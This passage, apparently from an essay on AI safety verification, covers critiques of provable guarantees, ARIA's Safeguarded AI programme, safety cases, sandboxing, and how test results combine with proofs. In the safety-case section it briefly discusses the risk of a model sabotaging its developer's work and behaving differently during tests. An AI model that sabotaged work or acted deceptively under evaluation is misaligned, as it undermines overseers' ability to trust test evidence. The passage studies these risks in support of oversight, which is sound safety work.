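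Dickson argues that the world model needed for biological harm is far out of reach. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. One commenter on the post calls this a straw man, because the actual proposals include narrower claims, such as that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain listed pathogens.

Activation guarantees avoid much of this problem because their world model is the network's own equations after the intervention. Proving that "France" stays behind "Italy" doesn't require simulating a cell, for example. The problem returns when the specification mentions harm, since whether a text is harmful depends on what people can do with it. Another of Dickson's objections applies fully to activation guarantees. A customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot directly check that the proof describes the model they are using.

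Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that a proof that treats its rounded numbers as exact will be irrelevant. He adds that using a world model does not solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about world models learned from data.

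The competition results support Hatfield-Dodds's point about size, at least for general claims about what a large network computes. But some useful claims can still be proved for large models. The formula at the output matrix is exact for models of any size, and BEAVER bounded the responses of a model with 70 billion parameters. Hatfield-Dodds also calls verification an important part of a portfolio, and objects mainly to overclaiming.

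*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's authors, answers both critics. A commenter on that post calls it "risible" to expect sound approximations of the world that are tight enough to be useful, and adds that monitoring a running system would be pointless if a guarantee existed. The first point is plausible because the bounds for transformers are loose. The second seems wrong to me as a general rule, because every guarantee is conditional, and monitoring can check the conditions. For example, the company with the dial has to check that α stays below the cap.

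*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a different kind of limit, which no amount of computing power removes. A sound verifier works from a fixed formal system, and some instances contain more information than that system can handle. The obstacle for the guarantees discussed here is computing time, since branch and bound can settle any such claim about a ReLU network but may take far too long.

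### What the programme's supporters now want to prove

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA that originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved so quickly that it no longer made sense to fund a team to build specialised ones. The programme moved towards tools that any capable AI could use to write verified software, such as a firewall for power grids and water systems.

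Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million from training models to building these tools, and Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The plan also takes up two of the critics' concerns. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. Anyone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are dealing with. Ammann says one line of work that could help is zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone check a claim without seeing the private data behind it.

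Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, goes further and proposes using the most powerful networks to write ordinary programs, along with proofs that the programs are correct, and deploying those programs instead of the networks. In Tegmark's tests, this succeeded for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Where it works, nobody needs to bound a network's activations, because the deployed program contains no network. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at what it does best. If so, companies will keep deploying networks for those tasks, and proving anything about them will remain difficult.

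### A proof inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. A proof can be one piece of evidence in such an argument, alongside tests and expert judgement.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", but acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague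 outside the team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and any of the senior reviewers can veto the run.

The evidence in such documents is mostly empirical. In a 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic relies partly on the judgement that the model is not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and found the evidence generally clear. A proof has the advantage of holding whether or not the model behaves differently during tests. But it would have to be about sabotage, and nobody has a specification of sabotage that a verifier could use.

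A safety claim can also combine tests and proofs. If 3,000 test runs produce no harmful response, we can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of runs drawn in the same way would produce one. That figure doesn't apply to a customer who searches for the worst steering vector, but a proof can extend it to that case.

Suppose the 3,000 runs used the unsteered model on typical prompts, with responses of at most 100 tokens. Suppose also that a proof at the output matrix shows that steering never changes a logit by more than 0.01. Steering can then make harmful responses at most 7.4 times as likely. With the same 95% confidence as the tests, their share therefore stays below 0.74% on typical prompts, even if the customer picks the worst permitted vector for each prompt. If customers also choose unusual prompts, neither the test result nor the combined figure applies.

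A stronger proof cannot make up for doubts about the other premises. Suppose reviewers estimate a 5% chance that the intervention set is incomplete, a 10% chance that the specification misses the harm, a 1% chance that the software differs from the verified model and a 5% chance that the important prompts are not covered. The chance that at least one premise fails could be as high as 21%. Doubling the certified radius would help only if it made the intervention set more complete. In the weapon example, a better specification would help more.

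*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It considered proofs about the code AI systems write and the measures that contain them more promising. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes plans to use one such measure, keeping models in sandboxed environments during research. A sandbox is ordinary software with a precise specification, such as a list of permitted network connections, so a proof about it avoids the loose bounds obtained for transformers and the problem of defining harm in text.
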